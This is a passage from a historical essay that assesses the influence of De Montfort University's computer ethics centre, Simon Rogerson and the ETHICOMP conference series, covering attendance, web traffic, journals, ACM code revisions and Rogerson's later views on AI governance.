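The example is easy because a visitor whose files vanish loses something that nobody has a good reason to take. Free speech online, which Moor also discussed, is harder because it can set freedom against security, and two cultures may hold both core values but rank them differently. Moor replied that much of the dispute is about facts that people can investigate, such as whether free speech makes a society unstable. He accepted that some disagreement would remain. His argument therefore supports a modest global ethics that rules out the worst policies and gives people common ground for discussing the rest, but not Górniak-Kocikowska's prediction that one system will replace the others.

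Moor also partly supported Maner. He thought the technology itself was unique, because a computer can do any task that people can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and logical operations. New uses will therefore keep creating the policy vacuums he had described in 1985.

A prominent American philosopher had thus engaged with the idea within months, but its later influence is harder to see. By October 2023 the citation index Crossref had recorded only 11 citations of Bynum and Rogerson's article, a low number given that they had announced a new generation of the subject in it. Scholars who took up the idea may have cited the individual papers instead.

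### Growth and attendance

Two Madrid universities hosted the 1996 conference, and its sponsors included the Spanish education ministry, a bank, a department store chain and IBM, according to Southern Connecticut State University's *ethicomp1996 madrid spain*. Erasmus University in Rotterdam hosted the third conference in March 1998. Luciano Floridi, later a leading philosopher of information, spoke there on the theoretical foundations of information ethics. The conference then moved to a new place every year or two. Rogerson's CV lists 13 conferences up to 2013, of which only two were in Britain, at Leicester and Sheffield, and only one was outside Europe, in Tokyo in 2007.

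A steering committee took over running the series from its founders, and attendees now elect the committee's members. The table lists the early programmes alongside later figures from Stahl and Ess, the ETHICOMP Steering Committee (2019) and its *Minutes Ethicomp SC meeting* (2021), which continues into 2023.

| Year | Papers | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 28 in the programme | Delegates from 14 countries |
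| 1996 | 44 in the programme | Over 300, from 20 countries |
| 1998 | 71 in the programme | No figure |
| 2015 | More than 90 submitted | No figure |
| 2018 | 99 submitted | No figure |
| 2020 | 120 submitted | No figure |
| 2021 | 82 presented | 100 registered |
| 2022 | 83 submitted, 74 accepted | 45 to 55 expected on site, 10 to 15 online |

The programme more than doubled in the first three years and then seems to have levelled off, since it had 71 papers in 1998 and 74 were accepted in 2022. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine reduced 2022 attendance, and about ten speakers withdrew.

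Rogerson, one of the conference's directors, reported in 1997 that over 300 people had attended the Madrid conference. The 2021 conference had about six registrations for every five papers, and at that rate Madrid's 44 papers would have brought in fewer than 60 people. Most of the audience must have come only to listen, and many were probably students and staff of the host universities. The figure may well be accurate, but it is a poor guide to how many researchers worked in the field.

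The committee's electoral roll is a better guide to the size of ETHICOMP's following. In 2021, everyone who had attended any of the previous four conferences could vote for new members, and about 60 of the roughly 200 eligible people did. ETHICOMP was therefore a specialist meeting with a small and fairly loyal following. It continued after Rogerson's directorship ended, and Universidade Autónoma de Lisboa's *ETHICOMP 2025* invited papers for another meeting in September 2025.

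Published totals of ETHICOMP papers differ mainly because they date from different years. The ETHICOMP Steering Committee gave a total of around 800 after eleven conferences, so its count dates from between the 2010 and 2011 meetings. De Montfort University's *Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility projects* gives the same figure alongside much later research, so the university evidently never updated it. Rogerson's history of the series, published in October 2015, gives a total of about 1,250 for 15 conferences.

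The dates do not explain the whole difference. Four conferences would have had to add about 450 papers, or more than 110 each, but the first eleven averaged 73 and the 2015 meeting received just over 90 submissions. Either the meetings between 2011 and 2014 were unusually large, or the two totals cover different things, such as full papers in one and abstracts in the other.

### The website

The centre's website held Rogerson's columns and articles, conference material, and links to other resources on computer ethics. One account dates its opening to 1997, and Rogerson was printing its address with his work by May of that year. But his CV lists a *Computer Weekly* report from October 1995 headed "Ethical issues database on the Web", so the centre may have put something online within months of its launch.

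In 2011 De Montfort University described the site as the world's leading reference site in the field, with thousands of visitors each day. Another published figure, over two million visits a year, is consistent with this, as it works out to about 5,500 a day. However, both figures come from the centre, and the yearly one is based on a mistake.

Its source is a report from the centre's own web server, which recorded 2,117,448 "hits" in the twelve months to 30 April 2003. A program called the Webalizer produced the report. *The Webalizer* (Barrett, 1999), the manual for an earlier version, defined a hit as any request that the server logs, whether for a page, an image or a sound file. Panix's *Interpreting Webalizer Reports*, an internet provider's guide for its customers, explains that one page with three pictures usually produces four hits. The program counts visits separately, starting a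 new visit when an address requests a page after at least half an hour of inactivity.

The guide gives a year of figures for one small site, which had 28,262 hits but only 538 visits, about 53 hits per visit. The monthly ratio varied from about six to 180. The centre's site had about 5,800 hits a day, which would be a little under 1,000 visits at six hits per visit, or about 110 at 53.

The centre's ratio of hits to visits could have been lower if its pages had few pictures. But even 2,000 visits a day would have required fewer than three hits per visit, which is hard to believe for a site whose readers came to look things up. Some visitors would also have been search engine robots. Traffic may have grown by 2011, but the most likely explanation for "thousands of people each day" is that somebody again mistook hits for visitors. A few hundred visits a day would still have been a respectable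 audience for a specialist academic site in 2003.

Links from other sites are a more independent check on the standing of the centre's website. Voice of the Shuttle's *Cyberethics*, part of a directory run from the English department at the University of California, Santa Barbara, described the site as a "metapage of computing-ethics resources", meaning a page of links to other pages. It also linked to two of Rogerson's articles. *Ethics in Computing Links*, on a site for teachers of the subject, included the centre among about a dozen recommendations and mentioned its online journal, but praised several of the others at least as warmly. The two lists show that American academics knew the site and found it useful, but they don't show that it was the leading site in the world.

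The centre and the conference organisers did less well at preserving what they had collected. The ETHICOMP Steering Committee (2012) asked a member to look into the long-term viability of the conference website, and the ETHICOMP Steering Committee (2015) discussed whether it could make old papers available. Two years later, delegates were still asking for a website listing at least the titles and authors of past papers, and the ETHICOMP Steering Committee (2017) noted that Rogerson was working on one. Bynum's university now keeps the early programmes and abstracts online.

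### The Information Ethics Library

In 2004 the centre and a consultancy called Communication Ethics Limited began a more ambitious online resource, with £11,500 from the East Midlands Development Agency, a regional body that wanted universities to work with business. Stahl, Fairweather and colleagues explained in *Information Ethics Library* that they had first planned a teaching database on a CD, which the consultancy would sell to companies. They then realised that the course would need more reference material than the staff of one university could write. So they decided to build a library first and ask everyone interested in the subject to contribute, as volunteers were doing for Wikipedia.

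The library had six main headings: diversity, privacy, professional issues, remote interaction, social issues and theoretical issues. A user could go from "privacy" to "surveillance" and then to "surveillance by the state", where the system showed a description, case studies and other texts, a bibliography and a list of authors. Guests could only read. Registered readers could also rate the entries, while contributors could add entries and change their own. Editors approved new material, set the library's policy and could alter anything.

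This arrangement protected quality better than Wikipedia's, which let almost anyone change an article immediately. But it made more work for the editors, and a reader who found an error had to write to the contributor and ask for a correction.

The team planned to make the library free, but also to arrange its contents into courses, restrict access to them and sell them. This raised a harder problem, because each contributor would probably own what they had written, while De Montfort University would own the database as a whole. A lecturer might happily give a case study to colleagues but object to a consultancy charging companies for it. Stahl and colleagues recognised the problem and asked other scholars about it, without proposing an answer. They could have asked contributors to choose whether to permit only free use or any use when they submitted an entry, though a library with mixed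 permissions would have been harder to sell.

Stahl and colleagues also admitted that the project had suffered from unclear definitions, disagreement about functions and changes of purpose, which they considered typical of information systems development. They were experts on the subject building a small system for people like themselves, so their experience suggests that knowing about the human side of development does not by itself prevent these problems. They had also wanted to find out whether students learn ethics differently online and face to face, but reported that they were no closer to an answer than when they started.

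It is unclear what became of the library. The university's 2011 leaflet promoted the centre's website and listed a project called "Doing IT Right" with the same regional funder, but did not mention the library by name. The omission may mean the library had not succeeded, since a successful one would have been an obvious thing to advertise.

### Journals and the ETHIcol column

Rogerson co-edited the ETHICOMP Journal from 2004 to 2013. According to a description of *The ETHICOMP Journal*, it was to publish two issues a year of around 30 papers each, all from the conferences. The conferences were producing about 50 papers a year, so the editors would have needed older material to reach 60. The first issue did include Maner's 1995 lecture. The journal worked more as an archive than as a selective publication, and adding its papers to the conference total would count them twice.

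The Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society (JICES) is a more conventional academic journal, which Emerald sells by subscription. Rogerson edited it from 2002 to 2021. It gave researchers a regular place to publish on the social and ethical effects of information technology, including work that had not been presented at ETHICOMP. The journal and the conference remained closely linked. A double issue in 2015 celebrated the conference's twentieth anniversary, and in 2017 the steering committee considered offering JICES a special issue of the best conference papers.

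The publisher, Emerald, had counted 129 downloads of Stahl and Ess's introduction to the anniversary issue by November 2016, fifteen months after it appeared. Introductions often attract fewer readers than research articles, and the count leaves out printed copies and copies circulated elsewhere. Even so, the audience seems to have been about the same size as the conference's.

ETHIcol, Rogerson's column in the IMIS journal, ran from 1995 to 2012. The early columns filled a single page and covered subjects such as the "information superhighway", training in ethics, and how to succeed at business process re-engineering, a fashionable method of redesigning a company's work. The format suited busy managers, and the column reached people who would never attend an academic conference. Like the centre's surveys, though, it mostly reached the institute's own members.

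After the column ended, Rogerson wrote on LinkedIn. His CV records 26,210 views for about 80 articles and posts between 2015 and April 2022, an average of a little over 300 each. A view may mean only that a post appeared on someone's screen, so fewer people probably read them.

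## How far the centre built the field in Britain and Europe

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, Bynum called Rogerson "a central figure" in the rapid growth of computer ethics in Europe. Some accounts that rely on Bynum go further and call Rogerson the field's prime instigator there. Bynum dated the growth from 1995, when he and Rogerson created the centre and organised what he described as the first computer ethics conference in Europe. He considered the conference a key factor in producing a "critical mass" of European scholars. Because Bynum co-founded the centre, his account should be compared with what other Europeans were doing and with another historian's description of the period.

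### Other Europeans and other histories

Several Europeans were working on the subject before the centre opened. Berleur, a professor at Namur in Belgium, must have begun his comparison of professional codes before he presented it in Leicester. Langford must likewise have begun his framework at Kent, and van den Hoven his work in Rotterdam on access to information, before presenting them there. The claim to the first conference also depends on a narrow definition, because the International Federation for Information Processing had held conferences called Human Choice and Computers since 1974, though these dealt more with the social effects of computing than with ethics by name.

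Müller's *The History of Digital Ethics* went back further, to the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Weizsäcker predicted that computers would transform people's lives and asked how individuals could stay free from "the control of anonymous powers". He wanted scientists to take a Hippocratic oath, as Prior later wanted computer professionals to do. He became the founding director of a Max Planck Institute that studied life in a scientific and technical world, which opened about 25 years before Rogerson's centre.

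More European institutions followed soon after 1995. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article lists van den Hoven's CEPE (Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry) conferences from 1997, his journal *Ethics and Information Technology* from 1999, Floridi's research group at Oxford, and Rafael Capurro's International Center for Information Ethics. The centre may have encouraged some of this, since van den Hoven had spoken in Leicester and his university hosted ETHICOMP in 1998. Rogerson in turn joined the editorial board of van den Hoven's journal and served from 2000 to 2007 on the board of the society that sponsors CEPE.

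European computer ethics had several founders, who supported one another's projects. The subject would probably have grown without the Leicester centre, but with fewer practitioners. Stahl and Ess thought ETHICOMP did more than its sister conferences to welcome people who build and maintain computer systems, while the society behind CEPE mainly attracted university philosophers and computer scientists.

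The centre is less prominent in other histories. In 2000 Bynum mentioned new research centres in England, Poland, Holland and Italy without naming the one in Leicester. Müller listed ETHICOMP among the field's institutions but left out both Rogerson and the centre. That omission proves little, because the list is short and not very careful. For example, Müller mistakenly expands the initials CEPE into the name of a European trade body for paint and printing ink.

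Müller's wider account is more useful. He described Moor's 1985 article and Johnson's textbook, both American, as still among the most cited works in the field. He also explained that such a field becomes established once computer science degrees include ethics, because universities then need people to teach it, and those teachers need textbooks and articles. On this view, the centre mattered less for new theories than for any lasting posts, students and rules it helped to produce.

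### The 1998 chair and the doctoral students

Rogerson became Professor in Computer Ethics at De Montfort University in 1998. TechTarget's contributor biography, *Simon Rogerson*, calls him Europe's first professor of the subject, but contributors usually supply such biographies themselves, and neither Bynum nor Müller mentioned the chair. He may well have been the first in Europe to hold that title, but Berleur and others were already professors working on the same questions under different titles. A chair also does more for a field if somebody else holds it afterwards, and Rogerson's CV covers only his own tenure, which ended in 2010.

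The doctoral students are firmer evidence. The CV lists 18 PhDs and three MPhils completed between 1999 and 2015. Eight of the PhD titles refer to ethics or privacy. Most of the other PhDs are about how technology is used in particular places, such as electronic government in Saudi Arabia or the internet in Libyan universities. One, from 2005, examined health workers' attitudes to artificial intelligence in medicine. Rogerson also examined 21 doctoral candidates at other universities, 15 of them in Britain, so other departments recognised his expertise.

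Rogerson supervised 18 doctorates in 16 years, a respectable number for one person, and some of the students stayed in the field. Rahanu worked with him on the analysis of failed systems, and Sara Wilford later helped him develop a method for assessing health monitoring. But many of the theses were in general information systems research, so the total overstates how many computer ethicists the centre trained.

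### Ethics guidelines for European research

Rogerson's CV lists him as author of the ethics guidelines for applications to the European Union's Seventh Framework Programme, which ran from 2007 to 2013. If that is right, this was his widest influence, because anyone seeking a European grant for computing research would have had to take account of the guidelines.

The European Commission did publish such guidelines, as a three-page annex to its guide for applicants to a computing call late in the programme. The statement that Rogerson wrote them comes from his CV. Another account credits him with leading their development, which suggests that other people contributed. The CV also shows that he sat on the Commission's Ethical Review Panel in 2005, so the Commission was already reviewing the ethics of research when he began writing. He probably helped to extend an existing system to computing.

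The guidelines could require applicants to discuss ethics, but that discussion need not change their research. A team that needs the money has an incentive to write a few reassuring paragraphs and then carry on as planned. Rogerson later complained that a culture of compliance was strangling discussion of ethics in industry and government, and a compulsory section in a grant application can easily encourage that culture.

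### The 2018 ACM code

Catherine Flick's work on the ACM's current code of ethics is better documented. Flick first attended ETHICOMP as a doctoral student, later joined the centre, and described the conference as a "community mentor" for young researchers. When the ACM began to revise its 1992 code, it appointed her to the seven-member executive committee in charge, where she was the only non-American. The committee's chair later explained that its members knew her work from conferences such as ETHICOMP.

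De Montfort University's *Rewriting the Association for Computing Machinery’s Code of Ethics* describes how Flick helped revise the code. The committee published three drafts and asked for comments on each. For the third, the ACM emailed about 75,000 members and received about 4,500 responses. The committee used Flick's analysis of these responses to write the final version of June 2018. She also rewrote the principle on copyright, patents and intellectual property so that it no longer depended on American law.

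The university wrote this account for a national assessment that rewards research for its effects outside universities, so it had good reason to emphasise Flick's part. The chair's testimony supports the account, but two of the committee's members, Gotterbarn and Keith Miller, already had ties to Rogerson, having announced the software engineering code with him in 1999. Still, the chair credited Flick with specific tasks, and the ACM's journal listed her as an author of the later drafts.

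The university did not mention Rogerson or the centre in this account. According to his CV, he evaluated the revised code in 2017 and 2018, and the ACM gave him an award for his contributions. He had also belonged to the ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics since 2007. The centre as an institution contributed only indirectly, by running a conference where a young European researcher became known to the Americans who were about to revise the code.

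De Montfort University reported that the International Federation for Information Processing was adopting the code, and that Google employees had used it to judge Project Dragonfly, a planned search engine for China that the company later cancelled. The adoption is a clear sign of influence, but the cancellation is weaker evidence because Google was also under pressure from the press, and employees could have objected without a code.

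### Judgements after twenty years

Three articles in the 2015 anniversary issue of JICES assessed the field, all by people with close ties to it. Stahl, who worked at the centre, wrote one with Ess, and they disclosed that they had chaired the two most recent conferences. Richard Volkman, who taught at Bynum's university, wrote another. Rogerson, the journal's editor, wrote the third. Such writers would normally be inclined to praise, so their criticisms deserve more weight than their compliments.

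Stahl and Ess thought ETHICOMP's most important achievement was a community that welcomed newcomers and open discussion, along with a body of published work. Its members also wanted to change how people develop and use computers, but Stahl and Ess thought how far they had succeeded was "open to debate". They recommended re-examining the conference's claim to practical relevance.

Rogerson (2015), in *Future vision*, was harsher. He concluded that people had learnt "very little" about how they create and apply technology, and that universities, industry and government had worked together "very little" on its effects. As a test, he read a 2014 ethics issue of the British Computer Society's magazine. He found that its writers repeated warnings from 1995, offered hardly any evidence or practical proposals, and ignored the society's own earlier work. Some of that work was his own, as he had served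 on the society's ethics committees from 1999 to 2013.

Rogerson then looked at the final reports of four European projects, including two he had taken part in, ETICA and the health monitoring project. He judged that only ETICA had an immediate effect beyond research, by influencing policy. The other reports mostly described how people might use their results. He found little sign that any of the four projects had built on earlier ones, and wondered whether some research served mainly to win the next grant.

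This is candid, but it is weak evidence for judging twenty years of work. One issue of a magazine shows only what a few writers chose to say, and a final report comes too early to record most of a project's effects. The return of an old question also does not prove that nobody has made progress on it. Privacy was a concern in both 1995 and 2015, but in between people had begun to carry networked computers in their pockets, so the field could have improved its answers considerably and still have fallen behind. Rogerson's evidence does support the narrower complaint that the centre's methods had not become routine among British practitioners.

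### Rogerson's remedy and the problem of compliance

Rogerson proposed a seven-point plan. The first step was to review publicly funded projects to find out whether they had worked with industry and affected real systems. The next steps were to identify organisations with good practice, find other active individuals, join them all in a network, and give them ways to communicate. The network would then develop a new vision of the subject that industry and government could accept, and challenge complacency wherever it found it.

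The network was largely a second attempt at the one promised at the first ETHICOMP. The plan named no organisation to run the network and no source of money. Stahl and Ess wrote that they could only endorse and applaud it, but they supplied neither an organisation nor money.

Rogerson left the work to the Millennials, then in their late teens to early thirties. He relied partly on a report by the telecommunications company Ericsson, which described them as creative, collaborative and at ease with technology. People can have these traits without caring about the ethics of technology, and the centre's own student surveys gave some reason to doubt that Millennials did care.

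Rogerson made a stronger case about teaching. He thought lectures by philosophers on the finer points of ethical theory would only make technically minded students more defensive. He wanted students to learn through activities, which tutors would lead at first and students would gradually take over, using practical tools such as SoDIS. He also objected to universities that include ethics in a degree only because a professional body requires it for accreditation.

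Volkman (2015), in *Computer ethics beyond mere compliance*, argued this objection more fully. He started from Rogerson's opening address to the 2014 conference, which contrasted "genuine sensitivity" to ethics with "mere compliance". People who merely comply obey an outside authority without caring about the rule's purpose. Volkman argued that compliance works only where somebody can detect a failure. An inspector can check that a company has a privacy policy but cannot enforce a duty to protect privacy as well as possible. Competition helps only a little, because most customers lack the expertise to tell careful software from careless software. The public therefore depends on professionals who care about doing the work well.

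Nobody can start to care about something just because a teacher orders it. Volkman compared caring to believing, since both are responses to what a person notices and not simple choices. A teacher can make students write the approved answer in an exam without convincing them, but can also ask questions and present cases that let them see for themselves why something matters. Volkman therefore defined computer ethics as an open invitation to inquiry. He welcomed theories as a source of questions but criticised courses in which students apply a moral theory to a case as if it were a formula from physics. He also warned that very abstract theories, including Floridi's and Bynum's, would not engage most computer professionals.

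The argument about detection is strong, and it also applies to Rogerson's ethical audits. An auditor can find a missing safeguard but cannot easily detect a lack of effort. Volkman had less evidence that inquiry makes people behave better, and cited one study he had co-authored. Caring may not be enough either, since some IMIS members felt unable to refuse work. They lacked power, and an enforceable rule can help because an employee can show it to a manager.

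### The centre since 2010

Stahl led the centre after Rogerson and made "responsible research and innovation" its main theme. This is the idea that researchers should consider a technology's effects, and involve the people it may affect, while they can still change it. *IT for a better future* (2011) connected this approach to the centre's work on emerging technologies. The approach is close to Rogerson's wish in 1995 to bring clients and users into development, but it is aimed mainly at researchers and their funders, not working programmers.

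De Montfort University lists eight later projects besides ETHICOMP, and five of them explicitly concern responsible research and innovation. They include the ethics programme of the Human Brain Project, a large European effort in neuroscience and computing, and ORBIT, which offers researchers a set of questions to ask about their own work. ORBIT is broadly similar to SoDIS, but it is meant for researchers rather than software teams.

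SHERPA dealt with what its researchers called smart information systems, which combine artificial intelligence with the analysis of very large data sets. For example, a program that learns from a company's past hiring decisions to rank new applicants can repeat old prejudices even if nobody wrote a prejudiced rule. Checking its specification would therefore not reveal the problem. SHERPA's researchers planned to study how these systems affect ethics and human rights, develop ways of dealing with the problems, test them with the people concerned, and promote the best ones. The university's description covers only these intentions, so it does not show whether the project changed any system or law.

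The centre's AI Global Governance Group ran a pilot study that used focus groups in 16 countries in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and Latin America to compare how people discuss and govern artificial intelligence. The study bears on the global information ethics that Bynum and Rogerson had announced in 1996, which they supported only with argument. Although focus groups cannot represent whole countries, they can show whether people outside Europe and America recognise the concerns that Western scholars attribute to everyone.

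These projects kept the centre active after its founder retired, which many small research centres do not manage. They also carried some of the risks Rogerson described in 2014, when he warned the field against letting grants set its agenda and against being distracted by imagined futures. He did not accuse the centre of either, but a group that depends on European grants has to study topics the European Union will fund.

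In January 2026 De Montfort University still described its own centre as "a key player in the international research network". The centre has more competition than it did in 1995. Müller observed that specialists in digital ethics had long worked at institutions on the margins of philosophy, and that the subject had begun to enter the mainstream only a few years before he wrote. Many leading universities now have institutes for the ethics of artificial intelligence. ETHICOMP was still active in 2025, but it has its own elected committee and so depends less on Leicester than it once did.

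### Rogerson on artificial intelligence

Rogerson has continued to write in retirement, increasingly for the general public. In De Montfort University's *DMU expert on the five big issues facing digital technology*, published in May 2023, he called artificial intelligence the latest technological "bandwagon". He complained that suppliers and politicians promoted it as the first choice for many problems and gave little thought to its long-term effects. He welcomed an open letter from that March in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause while developers agreed on shared safety protocols. He also agreed with its view that technology leaders should not make such decisions without wider society.

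The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but they did not. Rogerson described the proposal more broadly, as a pause in AI development.

His position extends the comparison with drug testing that he and Bynum made in 1995. The letter likewise put the burden of proof on developers, who should build powerful systems only when confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. But it applied that burden to creating the technology as well as using it. Rogerson had also widened his idea of who should take part, from the clients and users of a particular system to society as a whole. As before, the appeal was weak because it was voluntary.

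Summaries of his work on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, show a similar change of audience. In a 2017 editorial he called codes of ethics important but thought it "folly" to rely on them alone, because anyone can now build a system that millions of people use. A code binds the members of a professional body, and many of these new developers don't belong to one. His 2023 book *Imagine!* is therefore meant for everyone and uses poems, pictures and stories. In another piece he suggested turning to great thinkers of the past, some of whom foresaw machines with abilities like those of AI. They may help with lasting questions, such as who should answer for a machine's decisions, but they offer little guidance on testing a particular system.

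Rogerson's 2023 article also discussed Horizon, the accounting system that the British Post Office installed in 1999. Its faults produced false shortfalls in branch accounts, and courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters based on its records. Rogerson wrote that virtuous action by everyone who developed, maintained and managed the system could have prevented the tragedy. Honest disclosure of the faults might have stopped the prosecutions, but an engineer who wanted to disclose them would have needed protection from the employer and a court willing to listen, neither of which developers could secure through their own virtue.
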